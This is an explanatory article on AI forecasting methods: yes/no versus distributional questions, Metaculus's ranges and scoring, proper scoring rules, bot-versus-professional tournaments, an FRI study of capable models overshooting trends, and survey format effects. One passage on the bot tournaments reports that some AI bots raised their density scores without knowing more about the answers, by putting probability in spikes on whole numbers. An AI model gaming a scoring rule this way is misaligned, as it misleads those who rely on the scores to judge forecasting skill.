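# Yes/No Questions and Probability Distributions in AI Forecasting

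## What does a probability distribution say that a yes/no forecast leaves out?

Forecasts about AI mostly concern milestones, such as the first AI system able to do any job a person can do remotely, or quantities, such as a model's score on a test. Governments, AI companies and research funders use them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Whoever collects the forecasts has to choose between asking yes/no questions and asking for probability distributions.

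A yes/no question, or binary question, such as "Will the milestone arrive before 2031?", has two outcomes, and forecasters answer it with a single probability. A continuous question, such as "When will the milestone arrive?", has a number or a date for an answer, and forecasters answer it with a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over the possible answers. The two formats are closely related in theory, but platforms score them by different rules, and people's answers in one often don't match their answers in the other.

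The cumulative distribution connects the two kinds of forecast. F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives by date t. F never falls as t moves later, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. A yes/no forecast with a deadline gives the value of F at that one date. Someone who has the whole of F can read off the probability for any deadline, and can also calculate the probability that the milestone falls between two dates a and b, which is F(b) − F(a).

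Probability density is the slope of F. If F rises from 30% at the start of 2029 to 42% at the start of 2030, the density over that year averages 12% per year, or 1% per month. A quantile is the date by which F reaches a given probability, so F reaches 25% at the 25% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 25% and 75% quantiles are the quartiles. Forecasters can also build F from yes/no questions by asking about the same milestone with deadlines of 2028, 2031, 2035 and so on. Such a threshold series gives F at each deadline, but the values in between have to be guessed.

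### The same 50%, different plans

At the start of 2027, two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a milestone a 50% chance of happening before 2031. Ana gives it a 25% chance of happening before 2029, 75% before 2033 and 95% before 2045. Ben gives it 25% before 2028 and 75% before 2045. Both spread probability evenly between one quartile and the next.

| Probability that the milestone arrives before | Ana | Ben |
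|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2029 | 25% | 33% |
| 2031 | 50% | 50% |
| 2033 | 75% | 54% |
| 2045 | 95% | 75% |

Ana and Ben give the same answer to a funder who asks only about 2031. Suppose the funder is considering an emergency team that costs $1 million and prevents $6 million of harm if the milestone arrives during 2027, but is useless afterwards. Ana gives a 12.5% chance of arrival that year, so the expected benefit is $750,000, which is less than the team costs. Ben gives 25%, which raises the expected benefit to $1.5 million and makes the team worth funding. The funder is also considering a $1 million training programme for AI auditors, which produces its first graduates at the start of 2033 and is worth $3 million if the milestone has still not arrived. Ana gives that a 25% chance, so the expected benefit is $750,000. Ben gives it 46%, so the expected benefit is about $1.4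 million.

So Ben's forecast supports both projects and Ana's supports neither, although one project is a bet on an early date and the other on a late one. The problem is asking about only one date, and two more yes/no questions, with deadlines of 2028 and 2033, would have shown the difference. But a funder has to know which dates matter before choosing the deadlines, whereas a funder with a distribution can choose the dates after the forecast is made.

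### How Metaculus collects distributions

Metaculus, an online platform that gathers and combines forecasts from thousands of people, began with yes/no questions and added continuous ones in December 2016. Its announcement, *Me-calculus*, explained that users would spread a fixed amount of probability over a defined range, narrowly if they felt fairly sure of a value and widely if they did not.

The first curves were Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* replaced them with logistic curves, which look similar but leave more probability far from the centre. The cumulative form of a logistic curve is F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)), where m is the centre and s sets the width. Its quartiles lie about 1.1 × s on either side of m.

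A single bell curve is too simple for some beliefs. A forecaster may think that either present methods will reach a milestone by about 2029 or the field must wait decades for a new idea, which calls for a distribution with two peaks. Metaculus' *New feature* let users combine up to five bell curves, each with its own weight. If a curve centred on 2029 has 60% of the weight and one centred on 2045 has 40%, F at any date is 0.6 times F for the first curve plus 0.4 times F for the second.

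That is still roughly how the site works. Metaculus's help page tells users to shape a bell curve with a slider and offers "up to four" more, which matches the older limit of five if the four don't include the first curve. The site's code also has a mode for entering quantiles, and the developer lsabor (2026), in *issue/3857/feat/copying-distributions*, proposed a copy-and-paste function that handles both sliders and quantiles. People who submit forecasts by program have more freedom. According to Metaculus's technical documentation, they submit 201 points on the cumulative distribution by default, and these need not come from bell curves. Each step between points must add at least 0.005% probability, so nobody can rule out any part of the range entirely, and no step may add more than 20%.

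### Dates outside the range, and "never"

Every continuous question on Metaculus has a range, and each end is either closed or open. Forecasters can't put any probability beyond a closed end, which suits a question about a candidate's percentage of the vote because the result can't be below 0 or above 100. If an end is open, they can put probability beyond it, and the question can resolve there. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. The question's range ended on March 29, 2022, and the booster had not flown by then, so the official outcome was "later than March 29, 2022".

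An open end is almost necessary for "when" questions. Suppose the question about Ana and Ben's milestone had a closed bound at the start of 2045. Ben believes there is a 25% chance that the milestone comes later or not at all, but he couldn't include that in his forecast. If he scaled up the rest of his curve to total 100%, his probability for a date before 2031 would rise from 50% to 67%, while Ana's would rise only to 53%. The closed bound would make them appear to disagree when they don't. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends open bounds if there is even a small chance of a value outside the range, but also recommends keeping the range no wider than necessary.

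Probability placed beyond a date question's open upper bound can reflect different beliefs. If the range ends before 2046, a forecaster who expects the milestone in 2046 and one who thinks it impossible both put their probability there, and both get the same points for it. When Metaculus introduced open bounds, it said that such an outcome "can be considered 'never'", and that the new format in some sense combined date questions with "will happen by" questions. The probability inside the range is a yes/no forecast of whether the milestone will happen by the date the range ends.

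The possibility of "never" also changes what a median means. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a milestone never happens, and a 50% chance that it happens before 2031 if it happens at all, their probability for "before 2031" should be 40% (half of 80%). If they answer "When will it happen?" as though it were bound to happen, their median will be 2031, and a reader will think they give "before 2031" a 50% chance. If they give "never" more than 50%, there is no median date.

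### How much, as well as whether

A yes/no question about a quantity can leave out more information than one about a date. People in finance and risk management raised this complaint before the current interest in AI. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished bets with a yes/no payoff, which they called "binaries", from exposures whose payoff varies with the size of the outcome. They argued that most real exposures are of the second kind, and that rare extreme events and model errors do far more damage to them than to yes/no bets. Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare events. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who studies forecasting accuracy, mostly through tournaments of yes/no questions.

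In a later paper, *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb objected that researchers too often treat binary forecasts as a proxy for real-world payoffs. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, retells his example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which set out in 2007 to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate. The bank was right that prices would fall, but its hedge suited a modest decline, and it lost $10 billion when the decline was severe.

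Two forecasters can give the same answer to a yes/no question and still expect very different losses. Suppose both give a 5% chance that a cyberattack by AI agents causes more than $1 billion of damage. Each puts the chance of damage above x billion dollars, where x is at least 1, at 5% × (1/x)^a, but they choose different values of a. A larger a makes extreme losses less likely. If the damage exceeds $1 billion, its average is a/(a − 1) billion dollars, which is $1.5 billion for a = 3 and $6 billion for a = 1.2. An insurer who covers such attacks in full would therefore expect to pay $75 million on the first forecast and $300 million on the second. As a falls towards 1, the average grows without limit, while the yes/no answer stays at 5%.

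Tetlock still defends yes/no questions. Taleb and several co-authors argued in 2022 that forecasting tournaments are a wrong way to assess extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgments of events in the near future, not to assess extreme risks, and the organisers picked questions to which experts gave probabilities between 10% and 90%. They treat many decisions as a choice about whether to sound an alarm. Analysts supply the probability, and policymakers choose how high it must be before they act. Better probabilities help wherever policymakers set that threshold. On the paper's illustrative curves, catching half of the real threats means a false-alarm rate of 16% for skilled forecasters and 31% for ordinary ones. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would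 have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

This seems right for decisions that switch at a threshold, such as a company's promise to halt a project if a model passes a certain test. It's less convincing for the pandemic, because how high the alarm should be set depends on how many people might die, which is again a question of magnitude. Tetlock and colleagues largely grant this, since they accept that assessing extreme risks calls for continuous distributions. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that tournaments don't fit the statistical methods for extreme events. They also stressed the difference between the probability of an extreme outcome and its expected size, which are 5% and $300 million in the example above.

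### Wide curves and false precision

The width of a forecast is often its most useful feature when the forecast is about AI dates. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and one of the best-known proponents of early dates, had a public distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave the milestone only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His distribution put 28% of the probability in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have ignored 65% of the probability.

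When distributions are wide, forecasters with different medians can still consider many of the same dates plausible. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, each drew a curve for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal. When informed people differ that much, a narrow curve is hard to justify for any of them, and planners have reason to prepare for both early and late dates.

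The objection to a curve is that it can imply far more than the forecaster believes. Someone may have reasons to put the median before 2060 but none to prefer 2040 to 2050. Drawing a curve still forces them to choose how likely each year is, and readers can mistake that choice for a finding. Forecasters can instead report a set of curves, or a range such as "35% to 60% before 2031". A single yes/no probability has the same fault, but it commits the forecaster at only one point. A Metaculus curve does so at 201 points, most of them set by the bell shape and the positions of a few sliders. In the table above, Ben never considered 2033, and his 54% for that year comes from the rule that probability spreads evenly between his quartiles.

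A wide curve doesn't cover doubts about the model behind it either. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, a group that includes Kokotajlo, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which revised forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, and the group inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by that month. The forecasters took this as a sign that their model was wrong, although outcomes with a 4% chance do sometimes happen and METR's estimate was rough. They now give a 35–65% chance to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

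Curves are also hard to explain to the public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of rapid AI progress, and many readers took the year in the title as the team's prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. On a curve with a long tail to the right, the peak can come years before the median, and a headline has room for only one of those dates. A yes/no probability is simpler, but Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus has written that newcomers don't know what to do even with a forecast of 75%. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 can be summarized in one sentence with three dates: a one-in-ten chance by 2027, even odds by 2030, and at least a one-in-ten chance of a wait beyond 2050.

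## How is each format scored, and can the score change who looks accurate?

Once a milestone has arrived or its deadline has passed, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number so that people can compare forecasters. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six can expect 0.72 points for reporting 17%, but 0.80 for reporting 5%.

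Improper rules can also rank a worse forecaster first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five invented forecasters, including one who has the best information and uses it correctly and another who has the same information but is too pessimistic. The pessimist came first under an improper rule, while the better forecaster came first under both proper rules in the comparison, the log score and CRPS.

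### The formulas

The Brier score for a yes/no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. If forecasters believe the probability is q but report p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q, so the rule is proper.

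The log score is ln(p), where p is now the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. The main difference from the Brier score is that the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a forecaster puts 99.9% instead of 99% on the wrong answer, their log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while their Brier score barely changes, from 0.98 to 0.998.

On a continuous question, any exact outcome has zero probability, so the log score uses the log of the forecast's density at the outcome y, ln f(y). Measuring density per month instead of per year lowers every forecaster's score by the same amount, so the differences between their scores don't change.

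CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, uses the whole cumulative distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The term 1{z ≥ y} is 0 for dates before the outcome y and 1 from then on, so it shows whether the milestone had arrived by z. Since F(z) is the forecast for a yes/no question with deadline z, the squared difference is that question's Brier score, and the integral adds up these scores over every possible deadline. If the outcome is a date, the result is in years, and a forecaster who puts all their probability on one date gets a score equal to the number of years between that date and the outcome.

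### One event, three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters each spread their probability for when a milestone will arrive evenly over a range of years, and it arrives at the start of 2031 (2031.0).

| Forecast | CRPS (years) | Log density | Brier score, "before 2030?" | Brier score, "before 2032?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: 2028–2036 | 0.79 | −2.08 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Narrow: 2030–2032 | 0.17 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
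| Late: 2032–2034 | 1.67 | minus infinity | 0 | 1 |

The wide forecast has a density of 1/8 per year, so its log score is ln(1/8), or −2.08. Deadlines before 2031 add 0.14 to its CRPS because F had already risen to 3/8 when it should have been 0, and later deadlines add 0.65 because F didn't reach 1 until 2036. For the late forecast, 2031 adds 1 to the CRPS because F was 0 all year when it should have been 1, and the period when F climbs to 1 adds another 0.67.

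The wide forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before 2030 and 50% before 2032, so its Brier scores for those deadlines are 0.06 and 0.25. If the only question had been about 2030, the late forecast would have received a perfect score and ranked above the wide one, although it gave no probability to the true date. If the only question had been about 2032, the late forecast would have received the worst possible score.

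CRPS and the log score can disagree as well. A flat forecast from April 2031 to April 2032 misses the event by three months. Its CRPS is 0.58, better than the wide forecast's 0.79, but its log score is minus infinity. Both rules are proper, which guarantees only that the true probabilities score best on average. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasting systems in opposite orders. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) concludes that the choice of rule has to suit the application. CRPS gives credit for a near miss, which seems right for a planner who can tolerate an error of a few months. But its penalty can be too small, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that CRPS stays finite even if a forecaster gave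 the actual outcome zero probability.

### How Metaculus scores forecasts

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score and limits forecasts so that no score is infinite. Yes/no forecasts must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%. On continuous questions, Metaculus scales the range to length 1 and adds a uniform density of 0.01, equivalent to the 0.005% minimum per step mentioned earlier. It also caps the density at about 35, which limits the score a forecast can earn from a very sharp spike.

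The baseline score compares a forecast with an uninformed one. An April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formulas. For yes/no questions, the score is 100 × (log₂(p) + 1), so 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. For continuous questions, it's 50 × ln(f(y)/b), where b is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are. Metaculus chose the factor of 50 to make average scores in the two formats roughly match, so the fact that both averages were +13 in November 2023 doesn't show which format people handle better.

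If the milestone question above had a range of 2026 to 2046 with an open upper end, the wide forecast would get about +48, the narrow one +118 and the late one −228. If the range ended in 2036 instead, the wide and narrow forecasts would each lose about 35 points, even though the forecasters' beliefs hadn't changed. The gap between them would stay the same, so comparisons on the same question are safer than comparisons across questions. Metaculus's peer score compares each forecaster's log score with everyone else's on the same question.

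When the outcome falls beyond an open end of the range, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster placed beyond it as a yes/no forecast. If the milestone in the earlier example hasn't arrived by 2045, Ben's 25% on later dates gets a log score of −1.4 and Ana's 5% gets −3.0.

Metaculus also averages scores from a question's opening to its planned close, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. This can look unfair. If someone gives 90% to a milestone arriving within four years and it arrives after one, they score +85 while the question is open but end up with only +21.

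The zeros remove an incentive to exaggerate. A question with a deadline can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end, so without the zeros forecasters could raise their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing their job in the first week of the year and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without the zeros, honest forecasts of 24% and then 5% score +36 on average, while opening with 99% scores +68. With the zeros, honest forecasts average +56 and opening with 99% averages +48.

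### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its resolved questions about AI, 64 of them yes/no and 88 continuous. It scored two ways of combining its users' forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and pushes the result towards the extremes.

| | Brier score, yes/no | CRPS, continuous |
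|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus's scores don't show that its forecasters did considerably better on the continuous questions, although Metaculus concluded that they had. It rescaled every range to length 1, which turns CRPS into the average Brier score over all thresholds in the range. Many of those thresholds are easy, while people who write yes/no questions usually try to pick one that is in doubt. The rescaled score also depends on the length of the original range, so the wide forecast's CRPS of 0.79 years would become 0.079 on a ten-year range and 0.040 on a twenty-year one.

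Comparing each score with its baseline helps only a little. The Community Prediction beat the baseline by 17% on yes/no questions and 44% on continuous ones, but a flat distribution is easy to beat when the range is wide and forecasters know roughly where the answer lies. The 50% baseline for yes/no questions may also be easy to beat. About 70% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve No, and if the AI questions did too, forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the Community Prediction. A fair comparison would need both formats to cover the same events.

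In the table, the Metaculus Prediction was better on yes/no questions, but the Community Prediction was slightly better on continuous ones. One of the analysts added in a comment that this lead was clearer under the log score. The Community Prediction had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and pushing it further towards the extremes made those errors worse. The log score penalizes such errors more heavily than CRPS does.

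Metaculus has since run tournaments between AI bots and professional human forecasters. It compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals, and negative scores mean the bots did worse. To score a yes/no question, Metaculus divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals', takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of −14.8 means that the bots' probability was typically about 14% lower. The number of questions is in brackets.

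| | Yes/no | Numeric | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, April–June 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) | −32.9 (17) |
| Metaculus, January–April 2026 | −2.5 (63) | +3.5 (21) | −5.0 (9) |

The bots improved in every format and overtook the professionals on numeric questions, but Metaculus warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions about formats. Bots can also raise their density scores without knowing anything more about the answer. When an answer had to be a whole number, some bots put all their probability in spikes on the whole numbers, which people can't easily do with a mouse. If the spikes fill a quarter of the range, the density at each whole number is four times as high, which adds 69 points to a baseline score. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete type when it notices the problem.

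### Do more capable AI models make worse forecasts?

The scoring rule changed the result in a study from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 AI models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The study predates the current generation of models. It compared the models' forecasting accuracy with their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The comparison used Spearman's ρ, which is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

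The main test in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a simulated world. Computer players play Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building civilizations, and the researchers freeze each game at turn 60. The AI models get a written report on the state of the game and forecast what will happen at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. There are 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 continuous ones about quantities such as a civilization's cities or treasury. For continuous questions, the models give their 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and the researchers join these with straight lines to calculate CRPS.

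More capable models did better on CRPS at turn 90 (ρ = +0.67) but worse by turn 270 (ρ = −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). On the yes/no questions, they did better (ρ = +0.45). Lee and colleagues give +0.56 for turn 270 alone, using a slightly larger set of models.

Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the quantiles, to check whether the yes/no questions were just easier for capable models. For each of the four quantities that often collapse during a game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), they used the quantiles to find the probability that the outcome would exceed the median result across games. For the same answers, ρ was +0.50 with Brier scores and −0.51 with CRPS, so the reversal comes from the scoring rule.

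This happened because more capable models detected fast growth and extrapolated it further, which raised their 90% quantiles but left their 10% quantiles roughly unchanged. When the growth stopped, the outcome fell far below the upper part of their distributions.

The Brier score can miss how far a forecast is from the outcome. Of two invented forecasters, Carla gives an 80% chance of 1,000 cases of a disease and a 20% chance of 10,000, while Dev gives a 90% chance of 1,000 and a 10% chance of one million. The outcome is 1,000. On the question "Will there be more than 5,000 cases?", Dev's Brier score of 0.01 beats Carla's 0.04. But Carla has the better CRPS, at 0.04 × 9,000 = 360 compared with Dev's 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990.

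To find out what triggers the effect, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. The models saw 60 days of rising case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead, without knowing that a public-health measure would cut transmission. More capable models again did worse on CRPS (ρ = −0.62). When the researchers replaced the accelerating growth with linear growth but kept a sudden drop, more capable models did better (ρ = +0.61). One appendix instead reports no relationship for this control, but in neither account do more capable models do worse, so a sudden drop alone doesn't seem to cause the effect. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that continues, so it's unclear how the models would do on an AI trend that doesn't break.

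Real data gave similar results. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for American house prices before the 2008 crisis and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. These cases were chosen because their growth trends were known to have broken. The measles data, which were not chosen that way, cover 1,339 local seasons from 1928 to 1962. For measles, the correlation went from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

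### Is the result an effect of large numbers?

In a growing series, a few very large overestimates can outweigh everything else in an average CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes this problem for the weighted interval score, a close relative of CRPS. One remedy is to convert the quantities to another scale, such as logarithms, before scoring. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) discusses this approach for epidemics. With base-10 logarithms, Carla's CRPS is 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 and Dev's is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so the result changes back to a win for Dev.

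Merrill and colleagues reply that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to measure. After normalization, the correlation is −0.49 for the four collapse-prone game quantities, and they also adjusted the hyperinflation scores for the scale of each series. But dividing by a constant only stops large series from outweighing small ones, and a single huge overshoot can still outweigh many good forecasts. Their one logarithmic analysis compares versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and takes the logarithm of the finished CRPS. They don't report a correlation across all the models with the quantities themselves on a logarithmic scale.

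Other results in the appendices strengthen the objection. About 90% of outcomes should fall below a model's 90% quantile, but only 61% did at the end of the Freeciv games, and only 21% in the measles data at 16 weeks. The models' upper quantiles were usually too low, though more capable models came closer to 90%. On measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Since CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, their worse CRPS probably comes from thresholds above almost all actual outcomes.

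Some of the errors are very large on any scale, though. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that included the possibility that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high. In the simulated epidemics, the largest Llama 3.1 model's median CRPS was 34 times as high after it was trained to follow instructions as before. Because that figure compares medians, the failure wasn't confined to a few series.

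The study is strong evidence that a yes/no benchmark can miss huge overshoots, but weaker evidence that capable models are worse forecasters. Raw CRPS suits decisions in which the harm grows with the size of the error, such as how many hospital beds to prepare. A logarithmic scale makes more sense for quantities that people think about in doublings, such as the computing power used to train AI. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the scale before seeing the results.

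The Forecasting Research Institute's best-known comparison between AI and people is *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. According to Merrill and colleagues, ForecastBench reports only yes/no or threshold scores, so parity there doesn't show whether the models' distributions are as good as the superforecasters'.

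## Do people express the same beliefs in both formats, and how are their answers combined?

The best evidence on whether people answer consistently in the two formats comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016.

### The same milestone, twice as far away

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered questions about the future of AI. Half of them, chosen at random, got a fixed-years format, in which they gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities format, in which they gave the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Everyone kept the same format throughout the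 survey.

Two of the milestones describe human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any processing.

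| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Formats were assigned at random, so the two groups probably held much the same beliefs, and their medians should match if the format made no difference. Anyone who expects even odds within 20 years should also give at least 50% when asked about 20 years, so a median of 20 years in one group should correspond to a median of 50% in the other. The fixed-years group's median was instead 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. For full automation of labour, one group's median reached 10% at 40 years and the other's at 50 years.

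The gap also appears for narrower milestones. When one group was asked how likely it was that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. The other group was asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

The wording of the milestone affected the answers even more than the format did. With both formats combined, the survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The questions also differed in that only the one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about jobs came after questions about four particular occupations. Grace and colleagues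 don't know what explains the 69-year gap.

No one knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues said so in their 2024 preprint and gave the two equal weight. Researchers could eventually score both groups on the survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. They would have to include tasks AI still can't do, because scoring only the tasks AI has already managed would favour the fixed-probabilities group simply because its dates are earlier.

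The 2023 results are now old, but that round is still useful as an experiment comparing the two formats. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, which is a better guide to what experts expect now.

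### Which format is better at identifying skilled forecasters?

If a format captures what people know, people who do well in it once should tend to do well in it again. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues tested this with 1,147 members of the public and 36 questions about quantities. One question was about the dollar's closing value in Russian roubles on May 31, 2024. In the quantile format, participants gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five bins: below 80 roubles, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more.

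Participants completed five forecasting surveys. The correlation between their accuracy in the first and last surveys was .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins. Accuracy in the middle three surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles and 17% for bins. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if the questions in a set rank people in much the same order, ranged from .54 to .76 for quantiles and from .06 to .56 for bins.

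Quantiles were also harder to understand. Some participants gave five values that didn't rise from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Some sets of values decreased, and others rose and then fell like a bell curve, perhaps because the participants were trying to draw the density. Errors like these were more common with quantiles than with bins.

The experiment doesn't settle whether AI forecasters should answer yes/no questions. The bins covered the whole range of outcomes, so participants who used them were also giving a distribution. Five bins are equivalent to a series of four thresholds and give much more information than a single yes/no answer. Each format also had its own score, so part of the gap may come from the scoring, as simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest. When the outcome was close to what forecasters expected, the bin scores fell in a narrow range, which made it hard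 to distinguish skill. When the outcome was far from what they expected, only poor forecasters who had made a lucky extreme guess could get a perfect score. The results are a good reason to use quantiles to find talented forecasters, but they don't show that quantile forecasts are more accurate.

### Why a threshold series can contradict itself

Forecasters who divide 100% among date bins can't make a milestone less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. A threshold series allows this mistake because each deadline is a separate yes/no question. Someone can give a 40% chance that a milestone happens before 2028, then on another day give a 30% chance that it happens before 2031, without noticing the contradiction.

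A group's combined forecasts can contradict each other even if no member's do. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2028 and a 30% chance before 2031. Two others answer only the 2028 question, with 40% and 50%, and another two answer only the 2031 question, with 25% and 35%. The median is 40% for 2028 and 30% for 2031, which implies a −10% chance of arrival between the two dates.

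On Metaculus, the combined probability that an event happens by a certain deadline can be lower than the one for an earlier deadline, because users can answer some questions in a group and skip others, and the site combines the forecasts for each question separately. Metaculus notes that the combined forecasts need not add up to 100% even when only one of the outcomes can happen. Neither the average nor the median can fall as the deadline moves later if everyone answers for every deadline, nobody's own probabilities fall from one deadline to the next, and each person's weight stays the same.

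### Drawing a curve through three answers

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half gave years for fixed probabilities and half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, so analysts need a whole curve for each respondent to combine the answers. The years are also counted from the survey date, so even answers about the same number of years refer to different calendar years in each round.

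Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its cumulative form is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where t is the number of years from the survey, k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail to the right. It also approaches 100% eventually, so it leaves no room for "never". A computer chooses k and θ to make the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.

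The gamma curve sometimes fits well. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9, it gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50, which is very close to the median fixed-probabilities answers for high-level machine intelligence. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to match two of the points and miss the third, which in the worst cases was always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The squared difference is only about 0.01, so this miss added little to the error that the fitting rule minimises.

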